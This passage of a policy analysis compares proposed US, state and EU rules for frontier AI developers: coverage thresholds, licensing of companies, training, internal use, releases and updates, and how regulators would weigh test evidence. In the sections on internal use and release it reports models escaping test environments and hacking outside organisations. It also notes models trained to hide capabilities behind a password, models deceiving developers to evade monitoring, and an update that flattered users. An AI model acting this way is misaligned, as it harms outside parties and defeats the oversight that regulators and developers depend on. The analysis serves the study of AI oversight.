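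Obernolte and the Democratic representative Lori Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act from a discussion draft they published in June. The draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill introduced on 23 July has no such exemption in its lowest tier, so a laboratory with no income would be covered as soon as it began training a large enough model. Every developer in that tier would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of safety incidents. Large developers would also have to write a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit, and very large ones would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. These thresholds may change again, since Lau and colleagues cite a November report that Trahan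 was rewriting the bill.

The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold of $1 billion over 36 months averages $333 million a year, a third of the $1 billion a year in Anthropic's proposal (2026). Anthropic's proposal, which would certainly cover Anthropic itself, counts only revenue from AI, while California counts all of a company's revenue. A supermarket chain that trained a very large model would be in California's top tier because of its grocery revenue.

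Few sources name the companies that would be covered. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples for the June draft. That draft put its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Google and Meta exceed the revenue threshold, so only the compute threshold determines whether those duties apply to them. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in mid-2025 that five to ten American companies were producing frontier systems.

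Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework has the widest reach. Every AI company operating in the United States would need a public charter, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve the rest. The framework does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Amazon would clearly be included, since Jayapal has said it would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

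### Three invented companies

The rules give very different answers for companies that are not leading laboratories. Imagine three:

- A laboratory has trained its own model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It earned $8 billion last year and $12 billion over the past 36 months, in which it spent $20 billion on AI development. Investors value it at $300 billion.
- A start-up has downloaded an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and has used 10^24 more to adapt it for lawyers. It earns $5 million a year and is worth $80 million.
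- A bank with $20 billion in revenue pays for access to the laboratory's model and uses it to answer customers. It has never trained a general-purpose model.

| Rule | Laboratory | Start-up | Bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, strictest duties | Unclear; basic duties at most | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes, if the adaptation is "substantial" | No |
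| FRONTIER Act | Yes, top tier | Unclear; lowest tier at most | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | No, too small | No |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Yes, unless it shows the model is less capable | Probably not | No |
| Jayapal's framework | Yes, with approval by Congress | Yes, if it is an "AI company" | Unclear |

All of these rules would cover the laboratory, and no plausible change to the figures would alter that. Almost none would cover the bank, though a law based on use, like the Texas bill, would apply if the bank let the model help decide who gets a loan. The frontier laws may still affect the bank's contracts. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, advises businesses that buy models to check their agreements with developers for new safety and reporting terms. Whether Jayapal's framework would cover the bank depends on the definition of an AI company, which nobody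 has written. If heavy use of AI made the bank an AI company, it would need permission from Congress, since a bank that size is presumably worth more than $1 billion.

The start-up is the difficult case, and its answer depends on who counts as the developer of a modified model.

### Responsibility for modified models

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a model above its threshold. It does not define "substantially modifies" and sets no minimum company size, so a start-up that modified a laboratory's model could find itself in the same federal testing programme as the laboratory. Officials could ask the start-up for the model's training data, which it wouldn't have and might be unable to get. It is also unclear who "owns" a model. A bank that only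 rents access may not, but one that downloaded the same model to its own computers might well own a copy.

The FRONTIER Act can be read in two ways. Its count includes the original training run, so the start-up's version has used 2.01 × 10^26 operations. If adapting a model is a form of training, the start-up has trained a frontier model. But the count refers to changes that "the developer" applies to an earlier model, which may mean only a company modifying its own model. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications, which it defines in terms of changes to how a model is deployed, such as new features or the release of its weights. These criteria would help determine when a developer must publish a new report, but may not settle who the developer is.

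The European Commission gave a clearer answer in guidelines published in July 2025. They suggest that a company modifying someone else's model should take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The start-up used 10^24 operations, well below its threshold of about 6.7 × 10^25. The rule protects small firms well but does little to prevent misuse, because removing a model's safety training can take very little compute.

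When the original developer is abroad, it is hard to decide who should bear the duty. According to Mondaq, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which on paper includes Chinese and French laboratories. A foreign company with American customers has something to lose by ignoring these laws, but one that posts free weights on the internet and has no American office or assets does not, and an attorney general could have trouble collecting a fine from it. Regulators could then act only against the American companies that adapt its model, though those companies know least about how it was made. A workable compromise would be to hold them responsible for what they changed and have government testers download and evaluate the original model.

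### Cheaper training and evasion

A compute threshold can both miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. The Biden administration adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado cites projections from the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be some way behind the frontier by then, but their developers would still have to file reports under this threshold.

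Developers are learning to get the same ability from less computing. If better methods halved the amount needed each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2029 with 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the American threshold but still above the European one. OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024, and Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain that SB 1047 would not have covered it. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects a few months later. Such models do better when they spend more time on a question, and computing used to answer questions does not count as training. These results support Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that small models might prove as dangerous as large ones.

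This matters less if someone can change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its own, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department only raise the American threshold. Raising it would deal with the 200 models in 2030, but cheaper training would require lowering it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a joint resolution of Congress for a new definition, while California requires only a yearly reassessment. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capability may eventually be needed as the computing required for dangerous models falls. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct CAISI to develop one and keep it up to date.

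Companies can also plan their work to stay under a threshold. The laboratory with 20,000 chips could stop its run on day 164 and stay just below 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulators would respond by auditing training practices, which would make a good deal of work for both sides without making anyone safer. Under a spending test, a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. Courts have long had ways to treat related companies as one, and the FRONTIER Act and California's law both count affiliates together. Read literally, however, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary", so a subsidiary that the parent owns directly might not count. This looks like a drafting error that Congress could fix in one line.

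### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose to avoid much of this trouble by regulating companies based on their spending. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research towards general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Nobody would have to count computing operations to know who was covered. The proposal leaves open what covered companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive.

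Much of the case for regulating companies rather than individual models rests on dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, letting a foreign government steal it and build its own models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models might be harmless separately but dangerous together, for example if one can act on its own and the other knows how to make a pathogen. Dozens of small models, each below a compute threshold, might together do what a single large one does. A regulator that could look only at individual models above a threshold would miss most of these dangers.

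They compare AI developers to banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by running itself badly. American law therefore approves drugs one by one and supervises banks as companies. A developer that serves a model to millions of people and keeps changing it is more like the bank. Supervising the company would also reduce the problem Carpenter and Ezell raise of deciding when a changed model becomes a new product. A covered company would report regularly on any major new capability in any of its models, and would report big decisions in between, whether or not it called the result a new model.

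This is a strong argument about what regulators should look at once a company is covered, but a less convincing one for using spending as the trigger. Accountants would have to decide which research is aimed at general-purpose AI, and at a company like Google that could be as contentious as counting operations. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer near the threshold could cross it by spending more on safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a mixed design could be a sensible intermediate step, in which company-wide rules would apply once a developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act already go some way towards this by requiring large developers to describe their security and internal governance as well as their models.

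The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. A small developer using cheap methods could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, and a spending test would miss it. A low compute threshold might catch it, and a capability test would if anyone ran one. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because the newest risks would appear at those companies first. They admit they have no very good answer for the developers behind the leaders, and warn that strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models would seriously threaten personal liberty.

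## What would need permission: the company, the training run, the release or the update

A covered company could need permission to operate at all, to start a training run, to let its own staff use the new model, to release it, and to change it later. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's ban applies only to release. Jayapal's framework and the bill from Sanders and Casar would cover several of these activities.

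### The company

Jayapal modelled her framework, the National AI Charter Act, on the supervision of national banks, and has not yet turned it into a bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that a company would need a board that included a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer who reported to the board. Executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was meeting its safety and legal duties. The charter would need reapproval every ten years, and the government could withdraw it for particularly serious harm.

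Permission for the company is the only check that can come before any model exists. Later reviews rely heavily on evidence that the company produces about its own models, so its honesty and competence matter a great deal. A regulator could refuse a charter to a company that had previously hidden test results. It could also examine company-wide matters, such as who has the authority to stop a launch.

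But a charter provides little information about what the company will build, and ten years is a long time in this industry. A charter granted in November 2022, when OpenAI released the first version of ChatGPT, would not come up for renewal until 2032. Jayapal's framework therefore adds checks on individual systems. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them.

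This charter would be a poor way to judge safety, for two reasons. First, Congress itself would approve the largest companies, whereas a Treasury office charters national banks. Members would have no standard of proof to apply and could hold up a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Second, many of the conditions are unrelated to dangerous models. A chartered company could not take part in search or social media, so Google and Meta would have to break themselves up to qualify, however safe their models were.

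### The training run

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) draws on nuclear regulation to describe how a duty to notify could become a requirement to get permission. At first a company would only tell the government about a planned frontier training run. Later it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, covering the model's expected abilities, data security and testing plans, and independent assessors could comment on it. Eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield thinks sharing a risk assessment would add little work, since companies already plan such expensive runs carefully. Notification probably would add little work, but approval would also make companies wait.

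*Certified Safe* describes a more specific application. The most useful part is the company's forecast of how the model's test scores will rise during training. The company would have good reason to be accurate, because predicting too high would mean paying for security it did not need and predicting too low would risk a pause. The regulator could stop the run if the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through and the company expected it to improve a lot more. The company would also have to train in a data centre that the regulator had certified as secure enough for a model of the predicted ability.

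Theft is the main harm that a regulator can prevent only by acting before training, because a thief can copy a model as soon as its weights exist. The research organisation RAND sorts protections for weights into five levels. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a capable foreign state. A regulator that first checked security just before release would be doing so months after theft became possible.

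The regulator also has to find out about runs that nobody reports. Belfield suggests that governments allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of the newest chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run, but the test would not show auditors what it was computing.

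Sanders and Casar's bill, H.R. 10538, would stop advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and a separate approval to deploy them (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026). The department could set and adjust the threshold for "advanced" AI, and would have complete access to developers' data centres (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is still in committee, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again when the new Congress sits in January.

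The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, and its definition of superintelligence has already changed once. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could have argued that Astra was already illegal. The bill they introduced three weeks later covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to a press release in Orlando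 Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

The sponsors' summary gives no end date for the pause. It would last until the new cabinet department was running and had its rules and review procedures ready, which could easily take more than a year. An administration could write thin rules quickly to let development resume, or leave the rules unfinished to prolong the pause. A fixed deadline for the rules would reduce the risk of delay, but not the risk of thin rules.

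A regulator deciding whether to approve a training run can check the security of a building, but it can only estimate what the model will be able to do, because the model does not exist yet. Approval before training also does not address older models that somebody later improves cheaply.

### Use inside the company

Once training ends, a company can use the model to work on its own software and research without releasing it to anyone. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 in the U.S. Senate, would give the government no power to stop this, because it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". The government could still examine an unreleased model, because a developer would have to take part in the testing programme once it took steps to begin a training run, and would have to hand over the model's weights if officials asked.

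Unreleased models have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They also got into four other online services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it internet access. The sponsors of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence cite OpenAI's July announcement as part of their case. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had found a way onto the internet, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*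 from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

These cases support acting before release, but they also complicate the argument for outside testing. Anthropic's models reached the internet from third parties' test environments. A law that sent every frontier model to outside examiners would create more places from which a model could escape, so the examiners would need containment rules as strict as the developer's. Jayapal's isolated government facilities are a sensible answer to this risk.

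A rule on internal use would have to distinguish use from testing, because staff must run a model to test it. A workable line would be when they start using it for anything except evaluation. The company could then file a list of who had access, what the model could reach (the internet, the company's own code) and who was monitoring it. That line would not cover the hacking incidents, which happened during tests, so permission to train would have to include containment rules.

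Salvador's scheme covers a company's internal use of a model, perhaps with fewer tests for bias, but the rule would be hard to enforce. A company could copy the model after a supervised run and use the copy in secret, which Salvador rates among the most serious problems for the scheme. Employees who report violations may be the best defence. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned how it worked in 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them. AI staff would need legal protection to do the same.

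### The release

Review before release is the most familiar kind, and it is the last chance to stop an open-weight model. It is also when a regulator can first examine the product as the public will use it, including its filters and its training to refuse dangerous requests.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make a company take part in an Energy Department programme before releasing a model. Officials could ask for its code, training data, weights and design. They would attack the model with techniques at least as good as those they expected from real users trying to get around its safeguards, and give the company a formal report. The bill sets no pass mark and does not make the company wait for the report, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that did badly. The programme is meant to collect evidence for Congress, and the Energy Secretary would have 360 days from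 enactment to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A company that stayed out of the programme would be fined at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is under 5% of the $8 billion the hypothetical laboratory earned last year, so the minimum fine alone might not deter a rich company. But the courts could impose more, and few large companies would openly break a federal law every day.

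Salvador's regulator could refuse to allow a release. The company would have to write an argument linking its test results to each requirement. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card listing the conditions of release, and any other deployment would be illegal. The company would not have to fix every fault to pass. Retraining the model would mean repeating a large share of the tests, so the company might prefer to ask for a narrower release. That could be a good outcome, but it would also give the company a reason to leave a fault in place.

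The regulator would also need to know that it had tested the right model. Researchers have shown that developers may be able to train a model to appear less capable until somebody enters a password. A company could also get one model approved and release another. Checking records of the training run might help, but Salvador considers both substitution and secret internal use problems that need much more work.

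### The update

Salvador wrote in 2024 that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years, and Belfield expected a company to do a frontier training run only once or twice a year. A regulator could keep up with that pace. But companies update their models much more often between generations. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users excessively. A review of the original model could not have caught this fault, because the update introduced it.

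The usual legal answer is to require a new filing after a "substantial modification", but neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the FRONTIER Act settles what counts as one. Europe's one-third test decides who is responsible for a modified model, and was not designed to decide when a model needs another look. Legislators could choose among several tests:

| Test for a substantial change | What it would cover | What it would miss |
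| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute above a set share of the original | A large new round of training | Removing safeguards, which takes little compute |
| A higher score on tests of dangerous abilities | Training that makes the model better at hacking or biology | Dangers with no test, and loss of safeguards |
| A new kind of deployment | Giving the model a web browser, or publishing its weights | More training behind the same product |
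| Any change to the weights | All further training, including trivial changes | New tools or instructions that leave the weights alone |

None of these is good enough alone. A combination could work, in which the company gives brief notice of every change to the weights, tools or safeguards, and the regulator does a new review when scores rise by a set amount or the company weakens a safeguard. The regulator should compare each version with the last one it fully reviewed. Suppose that a rise of 5 points triggers a review and the company makes three updates worth 3 points each. If the regulator compares each version with the one just before it, no update triggers a review, though the score rises by 9 points in total. Comparing with the reviewed version triggers a review at the second update, when the total rise reaches 6 points.

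Salvador's scheme of notices and partial retests is close to this. People keep using the model during the retests, so the company can close a security hole quickly, but users may be exposed to a bad update for a while. Regulators could also avoid the wait by agreeing the permitted changes in advance, as the FDA does for some medical devices.

A model can also become more dangerous even if nobody changes it, because users find better ways to question it and outside programmers build better tools around it. Salvador's periodic retests would therefore use the best techniques available at the time.

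### One model from planning to its third update

The hypothetical laboratory plans a successor model using 6 × 10^26 operations, twice as many as its last model. The release-only rule below requires one approval before the first public release. The full set of requirements combines a company charter, Salvador's scheme and a separate approval for internal use.

| Month | What happens | Filing under the release-only rule | Filing under the full set |
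| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The laboratory plans the model | None | Planned compute |
| 2 | It prepares the training run | None | Application to train, with predicted scores |
| 3 | Training starts | None | Notice of the start |
| 4 | The model scores 70% on a hacking test, against a prediction of 40 to 50% | None | The result and new predictions; the regulator may demand better security or a pause |
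| 7 | Training ends and staff want to use the model for research | None | Application for internal use |
| 9 | Final tests finish | Test results and the model | The remaining test results and the model |
| 10 | Public release | None | None |
| 11 | Update 1 blocks a trick that gets past the safeguards | None | Notice, then a sample of the tests |
| 13 | Update 2 lets the model browse the web and run code | None | Application to change the deployment card |
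| 16 | Update 3 adds a round of training with 6 × 10^25 operations | None, unless the law counts it as a new model | Notice, then most of the tests; perhaps a new review |

The laboratory makes one filing in 16 months under the release-only rule. Under the full set it makes nine, plus five quarterly certifications for its charter. The month 4 filing is probably the most valuable of the extra ones. Under the release-only rule, the regulator learns about the model's hacking ability in month 9, after the model has spent five months under security meant for a weaker model and staff have used it for two months. The filing adds little work, since the laboratory runs the test anyway, but a pause would be expensive.

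The third update uses 10% of the original compute, so a law that borrowed the European one-third test would not cover it, though a test based on scores might. The second update changes no weights, but it might matter most to the public because it lets a model that is good at hacking reach other people's computers.

A full review of every update would be a mistake, however. If each review took three months, the fix in month 11 would reach users in month 14, and until then anyone could keep using the trick it was meant to block.

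## What evidence a company would submit, and how the decision would be made

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory has finished its successor model and applies to release it. No American statute specifies what the application must contain. Together, the developers' own proposals, the FRONTIER Act and *Certified Safe* call for tests of what the model can do, tests of its safeguards, proof that the weights are secure, a plan for monitoring the model after release, and a safety case that connects this evidence to a conclusion. The company would produce most of the evidence itself, so the rules must establish how far a regulator should rely on it and what happens when it is inconclusive.

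### The application

Capability tests measure how much harm the model could do without safeguards. Anthropic would limit them to four areas: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. To test hacking, for example, examiners might build a network with known weaknesses and record how far the model gets into it without help. They need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because anyone who stole the model or got around its safeguards could use its full abilities. Anthropic would require outside testers to guard this version in proportion to the damage its theft could do.

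Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from the model as the public will use it. Specialists try to get past the model's training to refuse and the filters around it. The share of requests the model refuses is a poor summary of the result, because someone with one reliable trick can get dangerous help even if the model refuses every other attempt. The regulator would learn more from how long the specialists took to find a trick and how many kinds of request it worked on.

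The security evidence affects how much the safeguard tests are worth, since someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. Anthropic would require a security programme covering the weights, the training systems and the company's internal processes, with regular mock attacks that include disloyal employees. The company would tell the agency what kinds of weakness it had found and how far it had got in fixing them. The public would see only a general description.

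A monitoring plan sets out how the company will detect misuse and faults after release, and what it will report. Proposals differ on how quickly companies must report. Anthropic would give them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both proposals would treat it as a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, adds in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that a company whose model breaks into another organisation's systems should promptly notify that organisation in writing. For an open-weight model, most of the monitoring plan would be empty, because the developer cannot see what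 people do with their copies.

In the safety case, the company states a main claim, such as that releasing the model will not significantly raise the chance of a biological attack. It then divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Anthropic wants a similar report every six months, though it doesn't call it a safety case. For each of the four areas, the company would describe the threats, the abilities that matter to them, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. Someone who reads only the public version should reach a similar view of the risk to someone who has seen everything. This standard is demanding because the company may black out trade secrets and security details.

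### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the expertise and capacity. CAISI would assess the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

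Anthropic's proposal would require each developer to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review. The government would also have some power to stop a dangerous model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the proposal, Amodei compared this power to the FAA's and wrote that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed".

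The proposal itself is looser than that comparison suggests. It offers lawmakers a range of options, and under the main one an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The company has not completed the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

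The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Unlike an airliner maker, a company under this option would not have to wait for a regulator's approval before each release.

| | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | CAISI | An independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency |
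| After a bad result | The company publishes it, responds, and decides whether to release | The agency may seek fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on use |
| If the review is late | The company may release | The missing evaluation is a violation |
| Who bears the cost of a slow review | The public, which gets an untested model | The company, which has to wait |

If reviews queue up, a deadline can let companies release models before their evaluations are finished. Suppose the law gives CAISI 60 days, its only team needs 45 days for each model, and three companies submit models on the same day. The team finishes on days 45, 90 and 135, so two of the three models can be released without a finished evaluation. Such a queue is a real possibility, since CAISI has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

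Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique that borrows OpenAI's title, that the requirement would constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, an extra 30 days would be enough for the second model but not for the third.

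Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason to deny CAISI a veto, because a veto would let a single government censor block a company's release. Publicity and the threat of a lawsuit would still put some pressure on the company. This arrangement is reasonable for harms that people can recover from, but for the worst harms it is the weakest part of the proposal.

A weakness of Anthropic's proposal is that one of its optional protections against political interference would forbid the agency to act on its own estimate of the risk. If the company and its evaluator both thought a model safe and the government's scientists disagreed, the agency could act only if it showed that the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access. The choice of evaluator would then decide most cases. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government could rate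 evaluators and assign them at random.

Both companies have since asked for more. In September Lehane called for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Neither statement included a request for a government veto over releases.

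Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation at the end of November. They include placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. A regulator could apply that rule without estimating the probability of a disaster, but somebody would first have to decide which safeguards match which abilities.

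### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's precautions would be acceptable if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Rep. Trahan's office calls this the benchmark for the private verifiers that very large developers would have to hire. A verifier would report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would correct any failings, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan was enough. The bill doesn't require any of this before a release, and it gives no method for estimating the benefits or the risk.

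The arithmetic is simple if someone supplies the numbers. Suppose that a year's use of the laboratory's model would bring $20 billion in benefits beyond what older models already provide. The catastrophe to fear is an engineered disease that kills a million people, which comes to $10 trillion if each death counts as $10 million. All these numbers are invented. If *p* is the probability that the release leads to the disease, the expected loss is *p* × $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh it when

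*p* < $20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.002, or 1 in 500

Refusing a harmless model costs $20 billion in lost benefits. Approving a disastrous one costs $10 trillion minus that $20 billion, or 499 times as much. The regulator should therefore approve the model only if it is more than 499 times as likely to be harmless as disastrous, which gives the same limit of 1 in 500.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss | Decision |
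| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.1 billion | $19.9 billion | Approve |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $19 billion | Approve |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 billion | Approve |
| 1 in 500 | $20 billion | $0 | Evenly balanced |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | −$80 billion | Refuse |

Experts could easily disagree by more than the difference between the third row and the last. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100. If the regulator thinks each is equally likely to be right, the average is about 1 in 200 and it should refuse. It should refuse even if it gives the second expert only a 20% chance of being right. The limit also depends on the size of the disaster. If the disease would kill 100 million people instead of one million, the limit falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000, and no one can measure a probability that small for an event that has never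 happened.

Even with perfect estimates, the bill's test would also fail to require some clearly worthwhile precautions, because a model passes as soon as its benefits exceed its risk. In the row with a 1 in 1,000 chance, immediate release is worth $10 billion. If three months of extra work on safeguards cost $5 billion in lost benefits and cut the chance to 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, and release after the delay would be worth $13 billion. Yet the model would pass the bill's test without the extra work. A better rule would require a precaution whenever it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

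The test, if taken literally, would also pass a model that was certain to cause a $2 billion cyberattack, because $20 billion in benefits is ten times as much. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but the patient who risks a drug's side effects may also get better from taking it, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model.

The bill also leaves open whether to count benefits that people could get from an older model, though it excludes dangerous information that they could easily find elsewhere. If the laboratory claimed $100 billion in total benefits instead of the $20 billion gain, its limit would rise from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100.

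The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the company had failed to fix it. Verifiers would face no similar penalty for being too strict, so they would have a reason to err towards strictness. But the company would choose and pay the verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient.

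Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency would consider only whether a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" remains, without weighing benefits. This avoids putting a monetary value on lives, but the agency would still have to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such harm is significant.

### What a clean test record can prove

A regulator might hope that tests would supply the missing probability. The earlier example of 3,000 drug patients without a case of liver failure is an instance of what statisticians call the rule of three. It gives the failure rate *p* at which *n* independent trials would all succeed only 5% of the time, which statisticians usually treat as the highest rate still plausible:

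(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

After 300 clean trials, the true rate could therefore be as high as 1 in 100, ten times the limit for the 3,000 patients.

Suppose a regulator will accept a model that gives dangerous help in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts, and the laboratory reports 600 attempts, none of which got such help. The true rate could still be 1 in 200. If the company has to prove the model safe, it must run another 2,400 attempts without a success. If the burden is on the regulator instead, it has no evidence that the model is dangerous, and the model is released. A single success in 3,000 attempts would raise the upper limit on the true rate to about 1 in 630. If the company then retrained the model to remove the fault, it would have to start the count again.

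Aviation has a much stricter target. Under FAA guidance, any failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers derived this number from accident records. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The engineers therefore set a limit of one serious accident per 10 million hours for all system faults together, and divided it among an assumed 100 possible failures. Flying could not confirm the result, because that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft in the air day and night.

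AI has no accident record that could be used to set a target failure rate, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's proposal contains one. The choice of unit would matter as much as the number. At a rate of one failure per billion conversations, a model that handled a billion conversations a day would fail about once a day.

AI does have an advantage over aircraft, because automated tests are cheap. At an assumed 5 cents each, 3 million attempts would cost $150,000, and a clean record would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in a million. But the rule of three assumes independent trials. Three million rewordings of the same 50 tricks are closer to 50 trials than to 3 million, and they don't test tricks invented later.

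### Whether the tests resemble real use

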